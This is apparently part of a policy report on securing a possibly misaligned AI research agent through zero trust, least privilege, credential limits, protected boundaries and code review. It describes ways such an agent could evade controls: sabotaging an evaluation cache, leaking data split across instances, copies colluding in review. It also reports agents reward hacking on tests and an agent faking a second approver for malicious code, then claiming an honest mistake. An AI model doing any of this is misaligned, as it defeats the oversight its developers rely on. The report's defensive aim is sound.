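Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much stricter arrangement, in which a small model writes the answers and a large one only answers ten yes-or-no questions about them. On school maths problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one right, the small model corrected 23% using the large model's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions, so the large model's knowledge added little. All the benchmarks also had checkable answers, which much research does not.

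Supporters of output limits therefore seem right about an agent that mostly sends text out of the enclave, but sceptics have a better case if its work also requires large logs and datasets to cross the boundary. Output limits should not be expected to protect small secrets. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that an adversary can use the same compression to leak more information per bit.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run their own code with limited output, 50 to work with the weights in isolation and 20 to make copies.

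These caps count people, so a developer could meet all of them while 200 copies of an agent had the same access. Counting each copy as a person would exceed the caps, but it wouldn't fit their purpose. The caps limit access because each extra employee adds a separate chance of a dishonest one. If one employee in a thousand is a threat, a group of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a group of 20 has about a 2% chance. Copies of one model would probably share the same goal, so cutting 200 copies to 20 would slow an attack but hardly change the chance that an adversary has access.

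No agent should have direct access to the weights or be able to copy them. All copies of the model can instead use the reviewed functions under one shared output quota. RAND similarly argues that better interfaces for people reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

The developer should also look at who can give the agent instructions. If 500 engineers can assign it tasks and the agent can open checkpoints, all 500 have indirect access to the weights, including those who aren't on the official access list.

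## Least privilege and zero trust for agents that work on their own infrastructure

Anyone who can give the research agent a task can indirectly use all of its access, so the developer needs a way to limit that access for each task. The usual way is to combine least privilege with zero trust, a design in which the network checks each request individually, wherever it comes from. Older networks check a user once, at the edge. NIST's guide *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares this to an airport where everyone who has passed through security can wander around the boarding gates.

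Zero trust is better suited to defending against a misaligned model than most security designs are. Rose and colleagues tell organisations to assume that an attacker is already on the network, as the research agent is. They also write about "subjects" rather than users, and these include applications and other non-human entities. Their guidance therefore allows for a misaligned agent, although they don't name one as a threat.

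### How a zero trust network judges a request

Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets, which they describe as ideals that an organisation may not fully achieve:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, including traffic inside its own network.
3. It grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
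4. Its access policy is dynamic and can consider the requester's identity, device, past behaviour and circumstances, such as the time of day.
5. It monitors the security of everything it owns and trusts no device automatically.
6. It authenticates and authorises every requester before allowing access, and keeps rechecking.
7. It collects as much information as it can about its systems and traffic, and uses it to improve the policy.

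Suppose the research agent tries to read a dataset. The request goes to a policy enforcement point, a gateway in front of the storage system. The gateway passes it to the policy decision point, which has two parts. The policy engine decides whether to allow the request, and the policy administrator carries out the decision by signaling the gateway to open or refuse the connection. The gateway monitors any connection it opens and eventually closes it.

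These components communicate over a "control plane", which is separate from the "data plane" that carries ordinary work. The agent can send a request to the gateway but has no direct route to the policy engine. It should be able to reach the storage system only through the gateway.

The guide briefly considers software agents that help run such a network. Rose and colleagues noted in 2020 that organisations were already using AI and other software to manage security, sometimes in place of a human administrator, and that it was still an open issue how these agents should authenticate themselves. They thought the biggest risk was that an agent would mistakenly block harmless activity or overlook an attack, and they recommended regular retuning. They also warned that an outsider might trick an agent into granting access or steal its credentials, especially if the agent needs only a simple key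 where a person would need multi-factor authentication.

In all of these cases, the agent is faulty or someone is exploiting it. Retuning corrects unintentional errors, but a misaligned agent could deliberately approve a few requests it should deny and handle the rest perfectly, so its error rate would look excellent. A developer should therefore keep the research agent out of decisions about its own access, however accurate it seems.

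### CISA's four stages and RAND's security levels

CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) describes four stages on the way to zero trust for identity, devices, networks, applications and data. RAND's 2024 report on model weights uses the stages as minimum requirements for its security levels. The last column applies CISA's description of access management to the research agent.

| CISA stage | RAND level | How the organisation grants access | What the research agent might hold |
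|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | SL1 | permanently, with periodic review | a storage credential that works until somebody cancels it |
| Initial | SL2 | with an expiry date and automated review | a storage credential that lapses after a month |
| Advanced | SL3 | by need and by session, tailored to actions and resources | permission to read three named datasets during one session |
| Optimal | SL4 | automatically, just in time and just enough for each action | permission to read one file when a job needs it |

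RAND sets no separate stage for SL5 and carries over the SL4 requirement. A developer at SL2 would meet the benchmark by giving its agent credentials that last a month, which is far too long for something that works as fast as an agent. CISA lets each area progress at its own pace, so the developer could bring the agent's identities up to the Advanced stage without waiting for the other areas.

The Optimal stage has a drawback when the adversary writes software. At the Advanced stage, people still manage privileged users' identities by hand, while at the Optimal stage, automation manages all identities and updates the policies. This helps against human attackers, because manual work is slow and people forget to cancel old accounts. But if the research agent helps maintain the automation, the developer has moved more of its access control into code that the agent can influence. CISA's model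 excludes advice on using AI within zero trust, so a developer could reach the Optimal stage without having considered this risk.

### Applying zero trust to the research agent

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is working on identity for agents. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asks how organisations should identify agents, limit their access and record their actions, but sets no requirements. It also asks how to prevent prompt injection and limit the damage. It doesn't mention misalignment.

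The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the abstract of Galluzzo's (2026) conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November 2026, the NCCoE had a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was still inviting more. For now, developers have to answer most of the questions themselves.

**Each instance should have its own identity.** If 200 copies of the agent share one account, the security team can't tell from the logs which copy opened a file, and can't stop one copy without stopping them all. SP 800-53 only partly helps. IA-2, its main authentication control, requires an organisation to identify its users and to link that identity to the processes acting for them. An auditor could accept logs that list all 200 copies under the engineer who launched them. IA-9, which requires services and applications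 to have unique identities, is a better fit, but none of NIST's baselines includes it, so the developer has to add it.

Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as its task. The research agent seems to need some of each. Each instance can have a temporary identity that records lasting facts: the model version, the task and the engineer who assigned it. The model version matters because a team that finds one instance misbehaving may need to restrict every instance using that version at once.

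One candidate is SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running software. The developer should use it, or something similar, for the agent's jobs as well as for the agent. A job should run under the identity of the agent instance that submitted it, not the cluster's own account, and should have no more rights than that instance.

AC-6, the least-privilege control, limits an agent's credentials to what its task requires. It is easy to apply to a task such as "compare these two data filters" but nearly useless for "make training more efficient", which could justify access to almost anything. Booth and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

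A practical answer is to start each task with a standard set of permissions and let the agent ask for more. The policy engine can automatically grant harmless additions, such as access to another public dataset, and send other requests to a person. Additions expire when the task ends, so access doesn't build up over months. A person, or a template that people maintain, has to define the starting set, because an agent that translates its own instructions into permissions chooses its own limits.

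The four credentials the agent holds would change as follows:

| Credential | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository token | reads all the training code | reads the folders the task needs and submits edits to one branch |
| Job scheduler account | shares a chip quota, with jobs running under the cluster's account | has a quota for the task, with jobs running under the instance's identity |
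| Storage credential | opens datasets, logs and checkpoints | reads named datasets and logs, and uses checkpoints only through reviewed functions |
| Permission to propose infrastructure edits | covers all the infrastructure files | covers a list of files that excludes access rules and logging |

SC-7(5), which is in NIST's moderate and high baselines, requires a network to **deny traffic by default** and allow only what the organisation has specifically approved. The agent and its jobs could reach the enforcement points, an internal copy of the software packages they need, and little else. Rose and colleagues add that a requester may not even be able to discover a resource without the gateway's approval. Hiding resources would be less effective against the research agent, which can learn what exists from the infrastructure files.

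Some services have to stay reachable, and Rose and colleagues mention DNS servers, which translate network names into addresses. An agent can leak short secrets through these servers by hiding them in the names it looks up. The developer can prevent most of this by having the servers answer the agent only for names on an approved list.

**An agent should not inherit an engineer's rights.** NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* describes how companies often run agents under a person's own account because it is convenient. The agent then has all of that person's access, and no one can tell from the logs which of them acted. The better rule is to give the agent only the rights that the engineer has (*E*), the task requires (*T*) and the developer allows agents to have (*A*), which is the intersection *E* ∩ *T* ∩ *A*.

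The rule also has to hold when the agent starts other agents, and each should receive no more than its parent's rights, usually fewer. NIST points to a draft specification, Transaction Tokens, which aims to reduce authority this way as one agent delegates to another. Engineers also need a firm instruction never to type a password or key into a conversation with the agent. Some agent software lets an agent ask its user for information, and NIST warns that this feature can be used to collect credentials.

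### Credential lifetimes at machine speed

Many companies issue credentials that last an hour or a working day. Those periods make sense for people, but an agent that takes ten actions a second can take 36,000 before a one-hour credential expires, compared with 360 for a person who takes one action every ten seconds.

| Credential lifetime | Actions by one instance | Actions by 200 instances |
|---|---|---|
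| 8 hours | 288,000 | 57.6 million |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 7.2 million |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 600,000 |
| 36 seconds | 360 | 72,000 |

A credential would have to expire after 36 seconds to limit one instance to the 360 actions a person takes in an hour, and after less than a fifth of a second to limit all 200 instances together to that number. Shorter lifetimes can't fully make up for the instances' speed and numbers, so the developer should also limit the number of actions. The limits can be generous for harmless actions, such as reading public data, and very tight for dangerous ones. Permission to delete a dataset, for example, might work only once.

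IA-5, the SP 800-53 control on managing passwords and keys, lets an organisation choose how often to replace each type of credential. A developer can therefore set a separate period for agents' credentials without changing the control. NIST can also set these periods in an overlay, so its planned overlay for agents would be a good place to suggest one.

Short-lived credentials are most useful against theft, because a stolen credential soon stops working. They do less against an agent that holds them legitimately, because the agent can keep renewing them. If renewal is automatic and unconditional, a five-minute credential gives the agent permanent access in practice. Each renewal should require that the task is still open, that the engineer still has the relevant rights, and that the agent has not reached its action limit.

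NIST notes that many keys and tokens work for anyone who presents them, and that people often leave them in configuration files and logs. The research agent reads both. Newer tokens can be tied to a private key, so a copied token is useless without that key. To stop one instance of the agent from passing its key to another, the developer can keep the key in a separate program that signs the agent's requests without revealing the key.

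Human approval can't fill the gap at this speed. If one action in a thousand needs a person's consent, a single instance produces 36 requests an hour and 200 instances produce 7,200, or two every second. NIST warns that people who face too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. It mentions that AI companies are working on an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" of actions in advance. A misaligned agent might write a misleading plan, but the policy engine could at least refuse any action outside it.

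### Drawing a boundary around what no agent may change

All of these limits depend on systems that the research agent may be asked to improve. If the developer wants faster training, some of the best improvements may be to the job scheduler, which also enforces the agent's chip quota. If logins are slow, an engineer may ask the agent to fix the identity system. The infrastructure files that set the number of machines in the cluster, an ordinary research matter, also set who can reach the log store.

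Rose and colleagues recognise that anyone who can configure the policy engine can undermine everything behind it. They say organisations should log and audit every configuration change, and restrict the tools that manage access policies to designated administrator accounts. A stricter control in SP 800-53, AC-25, describes a "reference monitor", an access-checking mechanism that nobody can tamper with, that every request must pass through, and that is small enough to test thoroughly. AC-25 isn't in any of NIST's baselines either, but it describes what a developer needs here.

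The developer can find the boundary in the following way:

1. List the systems that directly decide what the agent may do. For the research agent these are the policy engine, the policy administrator, the gateways, the service that issues identities, and the quota check in the scheduler.
2. For each one, list whatever could change its decisions, such as its policy files, the operating system underneath it and the pipeline that installs its updates.
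3. Repeat the second step for everything on the new list until nothing new appears.
4. Where the list has grown too long, redesign the systems so that fewer things can affect the decision.
5. Remove write access to whatever remains from every agent and every job that runs an agent's code. Only people should hold the administrator accounts.
6. Try to change each protected part using the agent's own credentials, including by indirect routes, and repeat the test when the systems change.

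The third step usually turns up surprises. For example, short-lived credentials depend on a clock, so an agent that can adjust the cluster's time server might be able to keep using an expired credential. The time server therefore belongs inside the boundary, although few people would think of it as part of the access system.

The fourth step keeps the boundary small enough to be practical. The scheduler doesn't have to be entirely off-limits. Engineers can move the quota check into a small program in front of it, which people maintain, and leave the much larger code that assigns jobs to machines open to the agent. The same approach works elsewhere:

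| System | What the agent may change | What only people may change |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | how it orders jobs and assigns them to machines | quotas, and the identity each job runs under |
| Identity system | a test copy with invented accounts | the live service, its keys, its list of rights and its clock |
| Infrastructure files | numbers of machines and sizes of disks | network rules, access rights and logging |
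| Training code | the model, the data processing and the experiments | the program that starts each job and attaches its monitoring |

Even when files are cleanly divided, an agent that controls how the scheduler assigns machines could deprive the monitoring software of computing power without touching a protected file. The developer can prevent this by giving the monitoring software its own machines, which the scheduler can't reassign.

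The developer should also consider what the agent can read. Rose and colleagues warn that an attacker can learn from access policies which accounts are most worth compromising. Moving the protected files to a separate repository hides them, although the agent may already have seen older versions. The agent will sometimes need to know why the policy engine refused a request, and a short error message can explain this without revealing the whole policy.

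The agent can still report a problem in a protected system and explain what it thinks is wrong, but a person writes the fix. If that person pastes in the agent's code, the only protection left is ordinary code review, with its weaknesses. The same happens if the engineers on the protected side use another copy of the same model as their coding assistant.

### What the boundary costs in research speed

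The amount of human work depends mainly on how much is inside the boundary. Suppose the agent makes 100 infrastructure edits a week, five of which touch protected parts, and a person needs four hours to write and test each of those five. That is 20 hours of work a week, or about half of one engineer's time. If the developer instead bars the agent from all the infrastructure files, people have to make all 100 edits. At four hours per edit, that takes ten engineers. The redesign in the fourth step takes a lot of work, but it could easily save more than it takes.

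The wait for an engineer may be a bigger drawback than the time the engineer spends. A person might take two days to get to an edit that the agent could finish in minutes, and any experiment that depends on the edit has to wait. A developer can estimate the effect in advance from its own records by counting how many of the agent's past edits would have fallen inside the proposed boundary and how many experiments followed directly from them.

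The checks also slow down ordinary work. If 200 instances each take ten actions a second, the policy engine receives 2,000 requests a second, and Rose and colleagues warn that a slow or unreachable decision point holds up everything that depends on it. They also expect the system to wrongly refuse some legitimate requests during a period of adjustment after installation. A well-behaved agent that is refused may try several other routes to finish its task, and the resulting alerts can hide those caused by a misaligned agent, so refusals are useful evidence only if they are fairly rare.

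Specialists disagree about how much productivity to give up for tighter security. RAND expects the smaller attack surface at SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity than earlier levels do. Its experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would noticeably harm productivity, collaboration or culture, and their estimates of the drawbacks and benefits varied widely.

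A sceptic could argue that so many restrictions remove much of an agent's value, because it is most useful when it can follow a problem from the training code into the scheduler and the network. The objection is serious for debugging, where the cause could be anywhere. One way to reduce the loss is to give the agent broad access to a replica, much as the SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues lets models experiment in confined environments. On a small test cluster with no real weights or secrets, the agent could rewrite the whole scheduler, including the quota check, and people would then decide which changes to carry over to the real cluster. Some problems appear only at full scale, though, and for those the agent would have to work with people or do without access to the protected parts.

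The boundary seems worth the burden for an agent as capable as this one, because the developer can't rely on any of the other access limits without it. A developer whose agent only edits documents or runs fixed experiments could reasonably use much weaker protection, since that agent has no legitimate way to reach the systems that constrain it.

### Permitted requests with a bad purpose

Zero trust can establish who made a request and whether policy allows it, but not why they made it. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious insider with valid credentials may still access anything the account is allowed to access. One reader commented on NIST's blog post that permissions likewise control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

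The best available help is what Rose and colleagues call a contextual trust algorithm, which compares each request with the requester's recent history. In their example, an employee in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day, and the system sends an alert when the number passes 100. This works well for people with steady jobs, but there are a few reasons to expect less from it with the research agent:

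- Its normal work varies enormously. It might read 50 files for one task and 50,000 for the next, both for good reasons.
- If the model was misaligned from the start, its history already includes the behaviour the system is meant to detect.
- An agent that understands the system could change its habits slowly enough to stay within the limits.

Comparing the agent with a different model doing similar tasks would deal with the second problem, though not the others.

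Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. Declaring a purpose would help somewhat. If an agent says it is evaluating one checkpoint and then requests another, the policy engine can deny the request. But this only tests whether the agent's requests match its declared purpose, and a misaligned agent can declare a purpose that fits the requests it plans to make.

Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each allowed. Suppose the agent opens a set of test questions, which it needs to evaluate models. It then edits the code that prepares training data so that the data includes the questions, submits a training run and reports the new model's excellent score. The policy engine would not flag any single request, and the developer would believe that the model is better than it is.

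Several instances can divide the steps of a leak between them. For example, one instance can read confidential research notes but has no outside connection, while another can send code to a public software project but can't open the notes. If the first leaves a summary in a shared folder and the second includes it in its next contribution, confidential information leaks even though neither exceeded its permissions. Giving every instance its own identity makes the leak easier to reconstruct afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

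The traditional defence is to control where information goes as well as who can open it. SP 800-53 covers this in AC-4 (information flow), and Booth and colleagues list data-flow tracking as an area their project may explore. The developer could label the notes and any file written by an instance that has read them, then block labelled material, and any instance that has read it, from outside connections. The second instance would lose its outside connection as soon as it opened the summary.

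However, the labels tend to spread. If an agent reads widely, most of what it writes will soon be labelled, and engineers will ask for exceptions so that work can continue. Labels are therefore most practical for a few very sensitive things, such as unpublished techniques. They also don't protect against the sabotage involving the test questions, because those questions never left the company. For that kind of sabotage, the developer needs people or independent systems to examine the result.

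### Signs that least privilege is failing

Access controls usually decay through small conveniences rather than one bad decision. NIST describes most of the warning signs as old problems in identity management that agents make worse. It also warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential that gives it more, so a mistake in an unrelated account can undo careful work on the agent's own. A developer should look for these signs:

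- several instances use one service account, or their jobs still run under the cluster's account
- an agent works through an engineer's login, or with a key that an engineer gave it
- credentials outlive their tasks, or renew without any check
- an agent has standing permissions that it hasn't used for a month
- "temporary" exceptions have no owner or end date
- keys and passwords appear in files or logs that an agent can read
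- accounts from finished projects or former employees still work
- engineers approve almost every access request within seconds
- an agent's identity appears in the change history of a protected system.

SP 800-53 already requires regular reviews of accounts and, in the moderate and high baselines, of privileges. It lets the organisation decide how often. A yearly review is too slow for agents that may complete thousands of tasks between reviews, but a script can check most of the list every day. The script and the list of exceptions it reads belong inside the boundary.

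Exceptions deserve the most attention because there is usually a good reason for each one. For example, an engineer might open a network route on a Friday so that the agent can finish an experiment over the weekend, and then nobody closes it on Monday. If every exception expires automatically after a few days, the engineer has to request the route again, and somebody has to decide whether the agent still needs it.

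## Code review and change management when the model writes the code

The research agent affects the developer's systems mainly by proposing code changes. Once a change passes review, it becomes part of how the developer trains and tests its models, and it stays in effect after the agent's task ends and its credentials expire.

For example, an engineer might ask the agent to speed up the nine-hour evaluation suite that the developer uses to test every checkpoint for dangerous behaviour. The agent could add a cache that stores each score and reuses it when the same test comes up again. If the cache looks up scores by the names of the model and the test but ignores the checkpoint's version, a new checkpoint can receive an older one's passing score without taking the test.

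This could be a common programming mistake, or the agent could have done it deliberately to make a particular checkpoint pass. The code is the same either way, so reviewers have to catch the problem without knowing the agent's intent.

### The standards that govern each step

Two texts for software producers add detail to SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) collects practices for producing software with fewer vulnerabilities. It was still the latest final version in May 2026, although NIST had taken comments on a draft of version 1.2 (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) until January 2026. A companion profile from July 2024, SP 800-218A, adds practices for developing AI models (NIST, *Secure Software Development Framework* project page).

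The other text is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for grading how well a producer protects its code. Version 1.2 has a source track, which covers how code gets into the repository, and a build track, which covers how it becomes a running program.

| Step | SP 800-53 | SSDF 1.1 | SLSA 1.2 | ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | CM-3 change control; CM-4 impact analysis | PO.1 security requirements | none | 8.32 change management |
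| Code | SA-10 developer configuration management | PS.1 protection of code | source levels 1 to 3 | 8.4 access to source code |
| Review | SA-11(4) manual code review; CM-5(4) dual authorisation | PW.7 review of readable code | source level 4 | 5.3 segregation of duties |
| Test | SA-11 developer testing; CM-4(1) separate test environment | PW.8 testing of executable code | none | 8.29 security testing; 8.31 separate environments |
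| Build | SA-15 development process and tools | PW.6 build settings | build levels 1 to 3 | 8.25 secure development life cycle |
| Signing | CM-14 signed components | PS.2 verification of releases | build levels 2 and 3 | 8.24 use of cryptography |
| Deployment | CM-5 access restrictions for change | none | check of build records before use | 8.31 separate environments; 8.32 change management |

None of NIST's baselines includes manual code review, dual authorisation for changes or signed components (CM-14). A developer on the high baseline has to add all of them through tailoring.

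### What each step proves about the cache

CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change need formal control and to consider security when it reviews them. The ticket for the cache shows that an engineer wanted a faster evaluation suite and that somebody agreed. If the company classifies speed improvements as routine, the change may never go through formal control.

The repository's history shows which account submitted which lines, and when. At SLSA's third source level, the repository must also enforce the organisation's rules continuously, so the developer can show that nobody bypassed them. SSDF's PS.1 protects code from unauthorised access and tampering, but the agent is authorised to submit its edits.

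**Review.** An approval shows that someone accepted the change, but not how closely they read it. The reviewer of the cache sees tidy code and a clear explanation, both written by the agent. The flaw is something missing from the code, which is harder to notice than an error in it. SSDF suggests using expert reviewers to look for backdoors and other malicious content, which fits this threat better than ordinary peer review.

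SLSA's fourth source level requires two trusted persons, defined as humans, to agree to each change. If the agent submits code under its own identity, two people have to approve it. But if an engineer submits the agent's code under their own name, the engineer counts as one of the two, even if they barely read it. The developer should therefore require that the agent's code always carry the agent's identity.

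Passing tests show that the code behaves as expected in the cases someone thought to test. Here the agent also wrote the tests, which store a score, retrieve it and confirm that it matches, but never use a second checkpoint. A model that overlooked the version number when writing the cache will probably overlook it again when writing the tests, and a model that left it out deliberately has no reason to test for it.

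Two SP 800-53 enhancements help. SA-11(3) has an independent party verify the developer's testing and lets the organisation define independence, so it can specify a person or a different model that had no part in writing the code. CM-4(1), which is in the high baseline, requires changes to be analysed in a separate test environment and lists "intentional malice" among the things to look for, without specifying whose, so the analysis can cover malice by the agent.

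**Build.** A build record, which SLSA calls provenance, shows which source code a program was built from and how. At the second build level, a hosted build service signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing keys away from the code it is building. This would stop the agent from adding something after review. But the cache was in the reviewed source, so the build reproduces its flaw.

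**Signing.** A signature shows who approved the code and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is harmless. If the pipeline automatically signs whatever passes the tests, the signature only confirms that the code went through the pipeline.

Control 8.31 in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 calls for separate development, testing and production environments, and the guidance in ISO/IEC 27002 advises that no single person should be able to change both development and production without prior review. For evaluation code, "production" means the machines whose scores decide whether a model is safe to use, though a developer might not think of them that way. The developer could add a trial period in which the old and new suites both score the same checkpoints. That would expose the cache, but only if one of those checkpoints failed a test that its predecessor had passed.

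SP 800-218A extends several of these protections to the materials used to develop AI. It calls for protecting training and testing data from unauthorised modification and for storing reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, separately from the AI models and data. This is good advice for the research agent's employer, but it has the same limit as PS.1 when the agent's access is authorised.

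### When one model writes, reviews and tests

Separation of duties weakens when the author and reviewer are copies of one model, since copies may already share a goal and tend to have the same blind spots.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a bad change 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If *p* is the miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both miss is

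*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation | Both miss a bad change | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | At least one of 20 bad changes gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 68% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 88% |

Adding more copies of the model improves review only slowly. Under the beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe correlated errors, it takes 14 copies with an error correlation of 0.5 to match two independent reviewers. So adding one person to one copy helps about as much as adding 13 more copies, provided the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. They are probably somewhat related, because some flaws are hard for anyone to see, and a person who knows a model has approved a change may read it less carefully.

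These figures apply to random mistakes, not to changes that a misaligned agent chooses to get past its reviewer. If the reviewer is another copy of the agent, the agent can find such changes without studying past reviews. It can review its own draft, revise whatever it would flag, and submit only a version it would approve.

A developer can measure how correlated two reviewers' ordinary mistakes are. Suppose engineers plant 200 bad changes and have both reviewers check all of them. If each reviewer misses 20, and 11 of those are missed by both, the joint miss rate is 5.5% and the correlation is 0.5. The test is worth repeating whenever either model changes. It can't show whether a reviewing model would deliberately let a real bad change through.

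### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Agents that work on the same code can also influence one another. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by cheating.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

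Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file that showed their teammates' code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Further experiments traced most of this increase to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

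In one experiment, a reviewer running on the same model as the workers read each submission and approved 1 of 172 cheats. This is evidence that a model can review the work of its own copies. But the cheats were blatant violations of a written rule, such as code that returns a fixed answer for one input, and nothing suggests that the reviewer wanted them to succeed. The cache, by contrast, breaks no rule that a reviewer could point to. The result suggests that a copy can be a very good check on open rule-breaking, but the experiment didn't test how well it catches subtle flaws or how it behaves when it shares a goal with the worker.

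Rejecting the cheats also failed to stop the cheating from spreading. Workers saw the cheats in the shared record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 workers then cheated too. A code repository is similar, because agents can read merged code and often rejected proposals. Hiding rejected proposals from agents seems an easy precaution, though Vaid leaves open whether it would stop the spread.

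The timing of a correction mattered too. After an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat in the team's chat, 20% of agents went on to cheat if the system had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the system had accepted it. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that its author can't see. In the developer's pipeline, that means keeping some tests out of the agent's reach and not letting the agent merge a change just because the visible tests pass.

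These rates may not apply directly to the research agent. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task had the same kind of faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. The agents were taking shortcuts, not carrying out a plan against their operator. That is little reassurance for change control, because a shortcut in evaluation code can do the same damage as sabotage.

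### How much code people still check

Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* adds that human developers then review that code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a survey by the company Sonar that also counted code AI had only assisted. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

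Google DeepMind is the developer closest to the example. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the numbers in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed human input. The share of change requests that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and a person checked every change before release. A leading developer can therefore have people approve every change, at least for now, but these figures don't measure how many bad changes the checks catch.

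*AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the security company Veracode, in which AI-generated code passed security checks only 55% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, so the current rate is probably higher. The figure also concerns accidental flaws, and a misaligned agent could write harmful code that passes every standard scan.

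The volume of code alone strains reviewers. The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton analysed records from more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that change requests rose by 23% after companies introduced coding agents, and the average time from submitting a request to merging it rose by 49%. The share of requests on which reviewers asked for corrections nearly doubled, and the proportion of employees doing reviews grew by 14%. AI tools took part in reviewing only 10.8% of change requests, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026).

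The rise in corrections could mean that reviewers are catching more or that the code got worse. The corrections do suggest that people were still reading what they approved. The longer waits are more worrying, because they put pressure on reviewers to skim. Boonstra, an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, describes an enormous change request that came from days of work on one feature, and says that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it (Boonstra, 2026).

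Geordie AI, a company that writes about governing agents, describes a case in which an agent pursuing a security objective submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created a second account, posing as a human, to endorse it. A human reviewer still caught the change. The agent claimed it had made an honest mistake and repeatedly tried to put the code back.

An approval from a second account doesn't prove that a second person approved the change, so developers should have reviewers confirm each approval with something an agent can't use, such as a physical key. Developers should also keep a record of rejected changes for human reviewers, so that whoever sees the next attempt knows about the earlier ones.

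### Choosing who approves a change

The developer has four main options, and it can combine them.

| Option | Main cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every change | reviewing time that grows with the agent's output | subtle flaws, especially when reviewers are rushed |
| People approve a defined critical set | less reviewing time, plus upkeep of the definition | harm that enters through code outside the set |
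| A model from a different family reviews every change | computing time and a second model to secure | flaws that both models overlook |
| Formal verification | writing an exact specification | anything the specification leaves out |

Suppose the agent's instances submit 1,000 changes a week, and a careful review takes half an hour. Reviewing every change takes 500 hours, or more than 12 engineers working full time. If only 10% of the changes are critical and two people each spend an hour on every critical change, the total is 200 hours, or five engineers. Each critical change then gets four times as much review, and the reviews take less than half the time overall.

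This doesn't make the other 900 changes safe. The developer can have people check a random 5% of them, but if ten are harmful, the sample has only about a 40% chance of including even one. Sampling is therefore better for estimating how often the automated checks fail than for stopping a particular attack.

**A reviewer from a different model family** is the cheapest way to add a check on every change. If it reduces the correlation between the two reviewers' misses from 0.5 to 0.2, together they miss 2.8% of bad changes, about half as many as before. The correlation is unlikely to reach zero, because developers train their models on much of the same public code. An outside company's model would also see the developer's training code, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fourth security level would forbid if the code reveals sensitive insights. A model that the developer runs on its own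 machines avoids this, but it may be less capable than the agent it reviews. The agent may also put text in its code or comments that misleads the reviewing model.

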